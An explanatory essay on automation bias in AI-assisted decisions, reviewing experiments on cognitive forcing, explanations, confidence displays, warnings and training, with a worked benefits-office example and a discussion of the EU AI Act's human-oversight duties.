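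Suppose the software labels 100 claims as fraudulent or honest and is right about 80 of them. Officers follow 95 per cent of the correct labels and 60 per cent of the wrong ones. The office then adds a step that makes officers think before accepting a label. They now follow 85 per cent of the correct labels and 30 per cent of the wrong ones.

| | Right advice followed (of 80) | Wrong advice rejected (of 20) | Correct decisions |
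|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new step | 76 | 8 | 84 |
| After the new step | 68 | 14 | 82 |

The step halves over-reliance, but it causes eight mistakes and prevents only six. If the software were right about only 60 claims, the same step would raise the number of correct decisions from 73 to 79. The gains and losses cancel out when the software is right 75 per cent of the time, so a safeguard that helped with an early version could do harm after an upgrade makes the software more accurate.

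The office might still prefer 82 correct decisions to 84 if the six prevented mistakes were false accusations and the eight new ones were payments on doubtful claims. To decide, it needs separate counts of how often officers follow and override right advice and wrong advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) records counts of this kind.

### Deciding first, waiting or asking for advice

Cognitive forcing began in medicine and aviation, with checklists and pauses that make people consider an alternative before they act, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026). Research on its use with AI usually starts from an online experiment in *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021). The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that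 was lower. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but in a quarter of the questions it missed that ingredient and suggested replacing another.

Some participants saw the AI's suggestion immediately, with an explanation. Others used one of three forcing designs: they answered before seeing the suggestion and could then revise their answer, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it.

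| Chose the right ingredient to replace | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The forcing designs reduced over-reliance from 64 to 48 per cent, but overall accuracy hardly changed. Judging from these figures, participants' accuracy on questions the AI got right fell from about 72 to 67 per cent. The AI was right on three quarters of the questions, so this small loss cancelled most of the large gain on the rest. Even with a forcing design, participants did much worse on the questions the AI got wrong than people who had no AI.

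Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three forcing designs, so their experiment can't show whether deciding first works better than waiting. Participants found the forcing designs more complex than the ordinary ones. They also tended to handle wrong advice best when using the interfaces they liked and trusted least, so a company that chooses its designs by customer satisfaction may reject the most effective ones.

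The researchers also worried that forcing might mainly help people who enjoy thinking hard. Over-reliance fell by 20 percentage points in that group and by 13 points among the others, though the smaller fall was statistically uncertain. But with forcing, the two groups chose the right ingredient about equally often when the AI was wrong (29 and 26 per cent), so the evidence for unequal benefits is weak.

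### Clinical tests of who goes first

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether clinicians should see AI advice before or after making their own judgement. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), 19 veterinary radiologists checked X-rays for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's output immediately, and eight saw it only after recording their own diagnoses. When the AI flagged a finding, the first group reported it 71 per cent of the time and the second 65 per cent.

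People who decided before seeing the AI's output agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. On findings about which radiologists seldom disagree, they were more accurate when the AI was wrong (66 against 62 per cent) but less accurate when it was right (94 against 96 per cent). Asking them to decide first was close to giving them no AI, since they changed only 70 of their 10,560 judgements after seeing its output, about 5 per cent of those that conflicted with it.

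Deciding first did not noticeably slow the radiologists' work, but those who did so found the AI useful for 17 per cent of images, compared with 36 per cent in the other group. With so few participants, that difference could be due to chance.

*Designing AI-Based Work Processes* reports the opposite result for accuracy. Physicians who received advice after making a diagnosis were the most accurate, followed by those who received it with the patient's information and then those without AI. Physicians who had diagnosed first were also better at telling right advice from wrong, and they gained more from good advice that contradicted them. The researchers attribute this to closer study of the case and of the AI's reasoning. But they had asked the physicians to think aloud, which may have made them consider the advice more carefully than the radiologists did.

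*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger trial, in which 70 American doctors worked through written cases. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis before answering scored 85 per cent. Those who answered first scored 75 per cent alone and 82 per cent after seeing the analysis. The difference between 85 and 82 per cent could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the first group scored about nine percentage points higher than the second. The second group's scores on those parts rose in 52 cases after they saw the analysis and fell in 12.

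The results may differ because deciding first helps only if people are still willing to reconsider. *The Devil's Advocate*, which describes an experiment with 30 physical rehabilitation specialists, suggests that senior experts can feel their authority is threatened when they are contradicted after they have decided. Outside medicine, *First Impressions* (2026) found that AI summaries of product reviews influenced people most when they saw the summaries before the reviews. People who read the reviews first often didn't revise their opinions.

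In urgent work, advice shown after users have formed their own judgment may come too late. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) tested recommendations for time-critical medical decisions. In 31 of 102 decisions with a wrong recommendation, participants had answered and moved on before it appeared. In another 58, they had already chosen an answer but could still change it, and they did so only three times. Participants avoided being misled by most of the wrong advice only because it had so little influence on them.

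### Explanations that users can check

Explanations can make bad advice more persuasive, even though they are meant to help users recognise it. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Lin et al., 2026) cites research in which explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers, as they did for the Swedish doctors in Rosenbacke's experiment.

*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes a similar result for members of the public. Explanations written by a language model raised their diagnostic accuracy by about 13 per cent when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21 per cent when it was wrong. If these are percentage points, the explanations would help on balance only if the AI was right more than about 62 per cent of the time. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when wrong advice came with a convincing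 explanation, though they deferred to the AI more if they saw its answer first.

*Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations of an AI's verdicts with 200 people who judged whether cars were worth more than $15,000. Participants answered, saw the AI's verdict and could then change their answer. Half also saw how much each feature of the car had contributed to the verdict. The researchers had altered some of the AI's input data so that its verdicts were wrong half the time.

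Participants who considered the AI more transparent were more likely to adopt both its right and wrong answers. Matschak and colleagues argue that transparency makes people trust the AI's competence and feel less responsible for the decision. But the experiment randomly assigned only the explanations, and people who already trust an AI may also rate it as more transparent. Receiving explanations had a correlation of only 0.105 with being led astray and 0.039 with being corrected. In a sample of 200, correlations this small could easily arise by chance. The experiment is therefore better evidence for a link between trusting an AI and following its advice than for an effect of explanations.

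Explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easier than solving the problem alone, according to research cited in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). For example, software might flag a claim because the childcare invoice is dated two months before the provider opened. The officer can compare the two dates in seconds and dismiss the flag if the software has misread one. If the explanation is instead that "address" contributed 30 per cent of the score and "income" 25 per cent, the officer would have to review the whole file to check the score.

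Easy checks mostly catch errors of fact. If the software flags a claim because the family paid a grandmother, the officer can confirm the payment immediately, but this doesn't show that such payments indicate fraud. An officer who already finds them suspicious may take the confirmed payment as proof. To challenge that assumption, the explanation would have to include how often claims with such payments turned out to be honest, among cases the office chose at random.

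Who takes part in these tests also matters. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Many of the nine paid online workers to do unfamiliar tasks. The evidence for automation bias was much weaker among experts doing realistic work, and the other four studies all used such experts. Experts may have more reason and more ability to check the advice. But because the survey compares different studies, the difference may have other causes, such as the realistic tasks being easier.

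### Displaying the system's confidence

A system can also show its confidence level to help users decide which advice to check. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, one group saw the AI's confidence as a percentage whenever it was uncertain. This group did not do significantly better than the group that saw only explanations.

Users may also pay less attention to the AI's confidence score than to how the system presents it. In *Who Goes First?*, the radiologists could see the AI's confidence in each finding, and the software flagged findings with a confidence of 60 per cent or higher. Radiologists who saw the output from the start reported 48 per cent of the findings just above that threshold, but 20 per cent of those just below it. A few points of confidence can't justify such a large jump. Among those who decided before seeing the output, the figures were 40 and 25 per cent, so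 the flag seems to have influenced them less.

A confidence figure can mislead even users who interpret it correctly. Such figures are well calibrated if, for example, 90 per cent of the verdicts given 90 per cent confidence are right. Developers usually check this against past records. If the benefits office has wrongly recorded many migrant families as fraudulent, a system can match those records perfectly and still give high confidence to wrong verdicts about similar families. The officer would then see the least reason to check the cases where the software had learned the office's own bias.

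### Showing the case against the advice

Software can show users contrary evidence instead of leaving them to look for it. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* recommends two tools for this, which it defends philosophically but does not test.

A reflection machine shows the user questions about a recommendation, such as why the system made it and whether another interpretation fits the facts. A defeater is a signal that something may be wrong with a recommendation, such as a warning that the underlying data are unreliable or evidence for a different conclusion. In the benefits office, a reflection machine might prompt the user to consider what else could explain a payment to a grandmother, while a defeater might display the bank record showing that the payment was genuine.

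The paper acknowledges that too many warnings could overwhelm users, and that people could learn to click through the questions as a formality. It suggests varying the questions and having them respond to what the user writes, but acknowledges that these tools won't suit decisions that people must make within seconds. It also argues that users are less likely to defer to a reflection machine because it asks questions instead of stating facts. That seems too optimistic, because an officer who reads "Have you considered whether this family has income abroad?" may become more suspicious even though the software has asserted nothing.

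A counterargument can also mislead users when the original advice was right. If the software gives correct advice on 80 claims in 100 and produces a convincing objection every time, officers will read four objections to correct advice for each objection to wrong advice. The tool improves accuracy only if its objections are more persuasive when the advice is wrong, which will be hard to achieve if the same model produces both from the same data. Researchers should therefore measure how many correct decisions officers reverse because of the objections, as well as how many errors they correct.

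Everett and colleagues tested something similar as part of a larger system. After the doctor and the AI each analysed a case, the software could list their diagnoses together, with evidence for and against each one. Doctors in both groups had access to this comparison, so the trial doesn't show what it contributed. The software also failed to display it in a tenth of the cases where the doctor answered first. An earlier study with the same cases found no significant benefit from an ordinary chatbot, which suggests that the new design helped, although the earlier participants had less experience with such tools.

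Some designs instead ask users to give their reasons. *Who Goes First?* suggests that radiologists could write down why they disagree with the AI about a critical finding. That could encourage them to agree just to avoid the work, and *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* warns that such rules make the software's answer the default. Matschak and colleagues propose asking for reasons when users abandon their first answer to follow the AI, but this would also add work when the AI is right. An office that wants neither the user's answer nor the AI's to be the default could require a short reason for every decision, or for a random sample.

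### Fairness explanations for parole decisions

Most of these designs aim to help users notice wrong advice. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) instead tests whether a warning about the AI's bias makes users' own decisions fairer. In the study, 48 non-expert Americans decided whether to grant parole to people convicted of crimes. The researchers used each criminal history for both black and white candidates and for both men and women, so neither race nor sex predicted who would reoffend.

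Each participant made some decisions alone, some with a simulated AI recommendation, and some with both a recommendation and a chart of the AI's supposed bias against one group. The recommendations were right half the time. The researchers generated the bias shown in the charts at random, so the charts gave no information about the recommendations.

Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made decisions significantly fairer than unaided ones. One of their measures is the gap between how often each participant denied parole to black candidates and to white candidates, regardless of which group was denied more often. But participants made more decisions when they had the charts, and the gap shrinks as the number of decisions rises. The last column shows the average gap for unbiased people who decide each case by tossing a coin.

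| | Decisions per participant | Average racial gap in denials | Gap expected from coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 8 | 27 points | 27 points |
| AI recommendation | 16 | 19 points | 20 points |
| Recommendation and fairness chart | 32 | 14 points | 14 points |

Each participant made eight decisions, judging only four candidates of each race. Denying parole to three candidates in one group and two in the other would produce a 25-point gap, which can easily happen by chance. The study reports a simulation in which the unequal numbers made no significant difference, but the coin-toss figures match the results so closely that the charts may have had no effect on this gap. A fair test would give participants the same number of decisions each way and check whether one race did worse on average.

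The charts did not change overall accuracy, which stayed at about 60 per cent, or significantly reduce agreement with the AI. Participants' average rating of the software's usability fell from 73 to 65 out of 100 when it included the charts. Showing officers evidence about a system's bias could still be worthwhile, but this experiment gives little reason to expect that it will correct the officers' own biases.

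### Whether deciding first creates false confirmation

Deciding before seeing the software's advice protects users' sound judgements, but when the user and the software make the same error, the software's agreement can reinforce it. Suppose the officer, working alone, would be wrong about 30 claims in 100, and the software is wrong about 20. If their errors are independent, the officer would be right about 14 of the 20 claims the software gets wrong, so deciding first could prevent up to 14 errors. If they share a bias and are both wrong about 16 claims, deciding first could prevent at most four.

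On those 16 claims, the officer would probably have accepted the software's wrong verdict whether they saw it before or after making their own decision. But when the officer decides first, the software's agreement could also make them less willing to open another document, ask a colleague or listen when the family objects.

*Who Goes First?* provides a little evidence against the idea that deciding first makes the AI's agreement more reassuring. If it did, radiologists who decided first should have been more confident and asked for fewer second opinions when they and the AI both reported a finding. In those cases, they asked for a second opinion 3 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent for radiologists who had seen the AI's output immediately. The two groups gave nearly the same average probability that the finding was present (90 and 89 per cent). But few participants asked for second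 opinions, some never did, and the comparison doesn't separate cases where the radiologist and the AI were both right from cases where both were wrong.

The trial by Everett and colleagues shows how software can make the problem worse. When doctors answered first, they pasted their answers into the chat along with the case. Although the model was instructed to disregard these answers in its own analysis, all three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared on its list in 48 per cent of the sampled cases, compared with 3 per cent in the group where the AI went first. The researchers checked only 58 cases, after the trial had ended, and the system used GPT-4, which is now old. Withholding the doctor's answer until the system has produced its own would prevent such copying, but not errors that the two already shared.

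The earlier studies of false confirmation asked all participants to decide before seeing the advice, so they could not compare this order with showing the advice first. Two other experiments used measures that miss false confirmation. Matschak and colleagues counted only changes between right and wrong answers, and *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a study of advice from several AIs, measured appropriate reliance only where the user and the AI initially disagreed.

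A trial could settle the question by randomly assigning half of the participants to record a judgement before seeing any advice. Within each half, participants would be randomly assigned to receive advice that repeats a common mistake, correct advice, or no advice. Researchers could choose the cases by testing them on other people beforehand, because asking every participant for an initial answer would make them all decide first. The cases should include some that most people get wrong without advice and some that most people get right.

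After making a decision, every participant could open one more document that reveals the correct answer, and then revise their decision. If deciding first creates false confirmation, participants who wrote down the common mistake and then saw the software repeat it should open the document less often, or correct themselves less often, than those who saw the same advice immediately. The groups without advice would show how much of this effect comes from committing to an answer. Another group could wait 30 seconds before seeing the advice, without writing anything down, to test whether a pause alone gives some of the same protection.

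## Warnings, training, monitoring and legal duties

Redesigning an interface takes time and usually the supplier's help, but an office can warn its staff about the software's errors immediately. It can also train them and test how they use the software's advice. Lawmakers rely heavily on these measures, although the evidence for them is more limited than the evidence on interfaces.

### What a warning changes

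Vicente and Matute tested two kinds of warning in three experiments. The experiments used the tissue images described earlier, and the AI was always wrong about one type of image.

Of the 175 students in the first experiment, some read that 20 per cent of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some read that 80 per cent were correct, and the rest saw no figure. The other two experiments had 198 and 243 online participants, some of whom read a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes.

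| What participants read | Errors with the AI, on the images it got wrong | Errors on the same type after its removal |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| First experiment: "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| First experiment: no figure | 29% | 19% |
| Second experiment: general warning | 15–19% | 13–14% |
| Second experiment: no warning | 24–35% | 24–31% |
| Third experiment: general warning | 32% | 15% |
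| Third experiment: no warning | 35% | 24% |
| Third experiment: general warning, but never any AI advice | 4% | 6% |

Vicente and Matute's results support a weaker claim than their conclusion that emphasising the AI's errors works better than emphasising its accuracy. Students who read the error rate did better than those who saw no figure, at least by the second half of the assisted phase. But the difference between 13 and 20 per cent was not significant, and a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in four. Vicente and Matute also cite experiments by Kim and Song in which either figure made people less willing to accept an AI's advice, regardless of the wording. An office loses nothing by stating the error rate, but it shouldn't expect the wording to make much difference.

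In the second experiment, the general warning cut errors from about 30 to 17 per cent. In the third, the same warning cut them by only 3 percentage points. The average reduction over the two experiments was about 8 points. Participants in the third experiment who read the warning and used the AI still made eight times as many errors as people who worked alone.

The warning may have helped more once the AI was gone. In the third experiment, warned users then no longer differed significantly from people who had never used the AI, while unwarned users still did. Vicente and Matute take this as evidence that the warning protected people from absorbing the AI's bias. However, the gap between warned users and those who had never used the AI (15 against 6 per cent) would have been significant if the test had not adjusted for many other comparisons, so some of the bias probably remained. In the first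 two experiments, warnings also made no detectable difference to how people classified evenly split images, which the AI had never advised on.

Users most need to know which types of case an AI gets wrong, and an overall error rate doesn't show this. The AI was wrong about one image in six overall, but it was wrong about every image of one type. Students who weren't shown an error rate later estimated it at 22 per cent on average, which was closer to the truth than either other group's estimate, but they still made the most mistakes. A benefits officer who knows that 17 per cent of scores are wrong can't tell from that figure that most of the errors concern families who pay a grandmother. A useful warning would name the type of case, but the office can only write one after it has discovered the pattern.

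We also learn little from these experiments about the downsides of warnings, because people could do the task almost perfectly by themselves and lost nothing by ignoring the AI. In harder work, a warning could make users reject advice they need. Vicente and Matute cite an experiment by Gaba and colleagues in which a warning about bias made people less likely to trust a fair model.

### Telling people that they are responsible

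Many organisations remind staff that the final decision is theirs. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) tested this reminder in *Check the box!*, where 93 participants used a dashboard showing an imperfect AI's assessments to choose applicants for two jobs. For each job, five of the ten applicants were better suited than the rest. Some participants read that the system could make mistakes, some read that they were responsible for the decision, and a control group got only general information.

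People who had read about errors checked more on some measures. For the first job, they opened an average of 15 pages at one level of detail, compared with 8 in the control group. For the second, they spent 32 seconds on the most detailed level, compared with 15 in the control group. But the two groups differed significantly on only four of the 18 measures, and three of those four concerned the same pages.

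The reminder of responsibility had no significant effect on checking. Participants who received it reported feeling more responsible than the control group, so they had not simply overlooked it. Kupfer and colleagues cite an older flight-simulator experiment by Skitka and two colleagues in which responsibility for overall performance or accuracy did reduce automation bias. A sentence in the instructions may affect people less than expecting to answer for their results.

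Neither message improved the choice of applicants. All the groups averaged more than four correct choices out of five, which left little room for improvement. Participants who had read about errors still rated their own decisions more highly than the control group rated theirs. This is slightly worrying because people who feel they have checked carefully may be less open to correction. Participants who opened more pages chose better applicants, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

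### Training with real mistakes

The most promising training lets people see the system fail. Kupfer and colleagues describe experiments on industrial process control in which participants who saw the system make errors during practice relied on it less in the test. In a flight simulator, people who learned about automation bias and were encouraged to check the system did better than people who were only prompted to check it. Two-person crews were as prone to the bias as individuals.

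Explaining a system's limits is less reliable. Vicente and Matute describe an experiment by Vered and colleagues in which participants knew that the advice could be wrong and that they could override it, but still followed wrong advice. Practicing the task didn't protect people in Vicente and Matute's earlier experiments either.

Evidence is weaker still for general AI-literacy courses, which teach what AI is and how it can fail. The West Point cadets did better than civilians, but not necessarily because of their training. To evaluate a course, an employer could give it to a random half of its staff, have the other half practice with mistakes made by the system they use, and test both groups some weeks later. The test should include both correct and wrong advice.

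This training, like a general warning to distrust the software, does nothing about selective adherence.

### A check that an organisation can run

An organisation can measure these tendencies in its own staff. Suppose the benefits office wants to know whether officers follow wrong scores more readily when the scores fit the stereotype that migrant families cheat. It takes 100 closed files on claims that a full investigation found to be honest, and makes two versions of each, one with a Moroccan surname and one with a Dutch surname. It gives both versions the same falsely high fraud score and makes sure no officer sees both versions of a file.

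The officers follow the score and open an investigation in 45 of the 100 files with a Moroccan surname, where the score fits the stereotype. They do so in 15 of the 100 files with a Dutch surname, where it contradicts the stereotype. The gap is 30 percentage points. The usual margin of error for a difference between two shares is

margin = 1.96 × √(0.45 × 0.55 / 100 + 0.15 × 0.85 / 100) ≈ 0.12

so the 95 per cent interval, the range of gaps reasonably compatible with the result, runs from about 18 to 42 points. With only 20 files of each kind and the same percentages, it would run from 3 to 57. The formula also assumes that the decisions are independent. If five officers judged all 200 files, one very prejudiced officer could account for much of the gap, and the true uncertainty would be larger.

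A gap of 30 points shows that officers treat identical files unequally, but they might do so even without the software. The office therefore also needs other officers to judge the same files without a score.

| Files on honest claims | Investigated with the wrong score | Investigated without a score | Added by the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moroccan surname | 45% | 25% | 20 points |
| Dutch surname | 15% | 10% | 5 points |
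| Gap | 30 points | 15 points | 15 points |

In this example, half of the gap existed before the software had any influence. The score seems to have added the other half, but that estimate is uncertain because it combines four percentages, each with its own uncertainty. Its interval runs from about −1 to 31 points. So a test large enough to reveal unequal treatment may be too small to show that the software made it worse. With 400 files in each group, the interval would shrink to about 7 to 23 points.

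The office should mix in files with correct scores too, so that it also notices officers who simply ignore the software.

To find out whether officers and the software make the same mistakes, the office needs a random sample of ordinary claims. Officers record a verdict on each claim before seeing the software's, and investigators who know neither verdict then determine the correct one. If officers are wrong about 80 of 400 claims and the software is wrong about 60, both would be wrong about roughly 12 claims (20 per cent of 60) if their errors were unrelated. If both are wrong about 36, the officers' own judgement could correct at most 24 of the software's 60 errors.

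Some of that overlap may come from skilful forgeries that would fool anyone. Shared prejudice is a more likely explanation if most of the 36 are false accusations against the same group of families. The investigators must not rely on the office's past decisions on similar claims to establish the truth, because those decisions may reflect the prejudice that the check is meant to detect.

### Planting errors in live work

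A planted error can harm people. If an officer follows a wrong score on a live claim, an honest family may go without money until someone corrects the decision. In a hospital, a planted diagnosis could lead to the wrong treatment. The benefits office should therefore use only closed or invented files, and intercept each decision before it produces a letter or a stopped payment. Emergency doctors and officers who approve targets may act too quickly for anyone to intercept their decisions, so they need a separate simulation. This is worth doing even though people who know they are in a simulation may check more carefully than usual.

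Staff should also know that the office runs such tests, even if they don't know which files it has planted. Airports do something similar, using software that adds images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags and tells the screener about them immediately afterwards. The office shouldn't discipline anyone over a handful of planted files, because a few wrong decisions could be bad luck. Officers who fear punishment may also start to override every doubtful score.

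Too many planted errors would distort the work. A hundred among 10,000 claims would hardly change officers' impression of the software, but a hundred among 500 would make it seem much less accurate than it is and delay decisions for families. An organisation can sometimes avoid planting errors by studying ones that occur naturally, as researchers did when a fault in Allegheny County produced wrong risk scores.

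### The duty to remain aware

The European Union's AI Act mentions automation bias by name. Its Article 14 covers high-risk systems, a legal category that includes many used in hiring, credit and policing. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a supplier must provide such a system in a form that enables its human overseers to understand the system's limitations, interpret its output correctly and "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on that output. The organisation that uses the system must appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them support, according to the Commission's *Article 26* page.

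As of December 2026, neither duty applies yet. Both were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them a few days before that date because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| High-risk system | When the duties apply |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, for example in employment, education, credit or law enforcement | From 2 December 2027 |
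| Systems in regulated products such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market before those dates | Only after a significant change in design |
| Systems already on the market and intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The fields in the first two rows are examples from the National Law Review. Software that scores benefit claims would probably count as high-risk, since the Act lists systems that public authorities use to decide who receives or keeps public assistance. If the benefits office buys its software before December 2027 and the supplier doesn't change the design significantly, the office could use it until August 2030 without meeting these duties. The exception can also cover other copies of the same model, even if the supplier sells them after the deadline.

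Medical devices may eventually face lighter rules. The amendments allow the Commission to limit individual requirements, including the one on human oversight, where existing product law protects people equally well. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify those cases.

A weaker duty on training already applies. Suppliers and users of AI must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but since July 2026 the law has stated that they don't have to guarantee any particular level. An employer could probably comply by offering a short course, even if it didn't change how anyone used the software.

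The amendments do remove one obstacle to monitoring. An office that wants to compare how its officers treat different ethnic groups on real claims may need data on ethnic origin, which European law normally forbids it to process. Organisations that use high-risk systems may now process such data in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias, if other data, including artificial or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must restrict access, keep the data from third parties and delete it afterwards. The law specifically mentions cases in which a system's outputs influence its later inputs, as happens when fraud scores decide which claims officers check. The law does not oblige these organisations to look for bias, however.

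### Doctors and soldiers under other rules

In the United States, federal law exempts some clinical decision support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that doctors can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software. In its 2022 guidance, the US Food and Drug Administration raised concern about automation bias, particularly when doctors have to act quickly. In January 2026, the agency relaxed the guidance for some software that gives a single recommendation. The exemption depends partly on doctors being able to check a recommendation, but the dermatologists who accepted CORA's wrong answers were able to check its sources.

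The EU's AI Act does not apply to purely military systems, but more than 50 countries have endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. It calls on states to train the people who use or approve military AI so that they understand its limits and are less prone to automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on it. The declaration isn't legally binding and doesn't set a standard for the training.

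Governments have also been negotiating a text on autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva. Drafts from 2025 would require "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over weapons that can select and attack a target without further human action. The drafts may therefore not cover software that recommends a target and leaves the approval to an officer, even if the officer approves every recommendation within seconds and exercises very little judgement.

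### Whether the law asks too much of human overseers

Critics object that these rules depend on a human check that often fails. Awareness is a particularly weak safeguard. In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, 85 per cent of the participants who had read the warning and used the AI said they had noticed errors in its advice, yet they misclassified about a third of the images the AI got wrong. Most of them had remained aware of the risk, on a literal reading of Article 14. The professionals in the Commission's own experiment followed a discriminatory system as often as a fair one. In the American hiring experiment, most shortlists favoured the same group as the biased advice.

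*Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act, by concentrating on suppliers, does too little about the design of systems and the conditions in which people use them, which both contribute to automation bias. A supplier can put a warning in the manual, but it can't control how many cases an employer gives each officer. The paper also argues that regulators will struggle to enforce a duty about awareness of the bias. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the researcher Johannes Walter complains that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea".

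The clause on automation bias also doesn't address selective adherence or errors that overseers share with the system. The Act separately requires suppliers to look for bias in their data, which could reduce shared errors but not selective adherence.

Defenders of the Act can reply that human oversight is only one of several protections, since the Act also sets requirements for accuracy and data. Imperfect oversight can still be useful, as when child-protection staff in Allegheny County offset part of the screening tool's bias. And without someone authorized to overrule the software, nobody could act on an obvious error once it was discovered.

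That reply justifies keeping a human in the process, but not treating their approval as proof that a decision is sound. The Commission has to issue guidelines on how Articles 14 and 26 apply, and it could narrow the disagreement by using them to tell organisations to measure how many wrong recommendations their overseers catch and whether the rate differs between groups. Ben Green, who ran the 2019 experiments with Yiling Chen on defendants' risk scores, would go further. He proposes that institutions should have to justify and evaluate a system, and submit it to democratic review, instead of relying on individual overseers.

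Small organisations would find it hard to meet such requirements alone. A town with three benefits officers could not produce the hundreds of judgements in the example above, so the supplier or a national agency would have to run the test across many offices. Each office would still need to check its own results, because a national average could hide a town where officers follow the scores for only one group.
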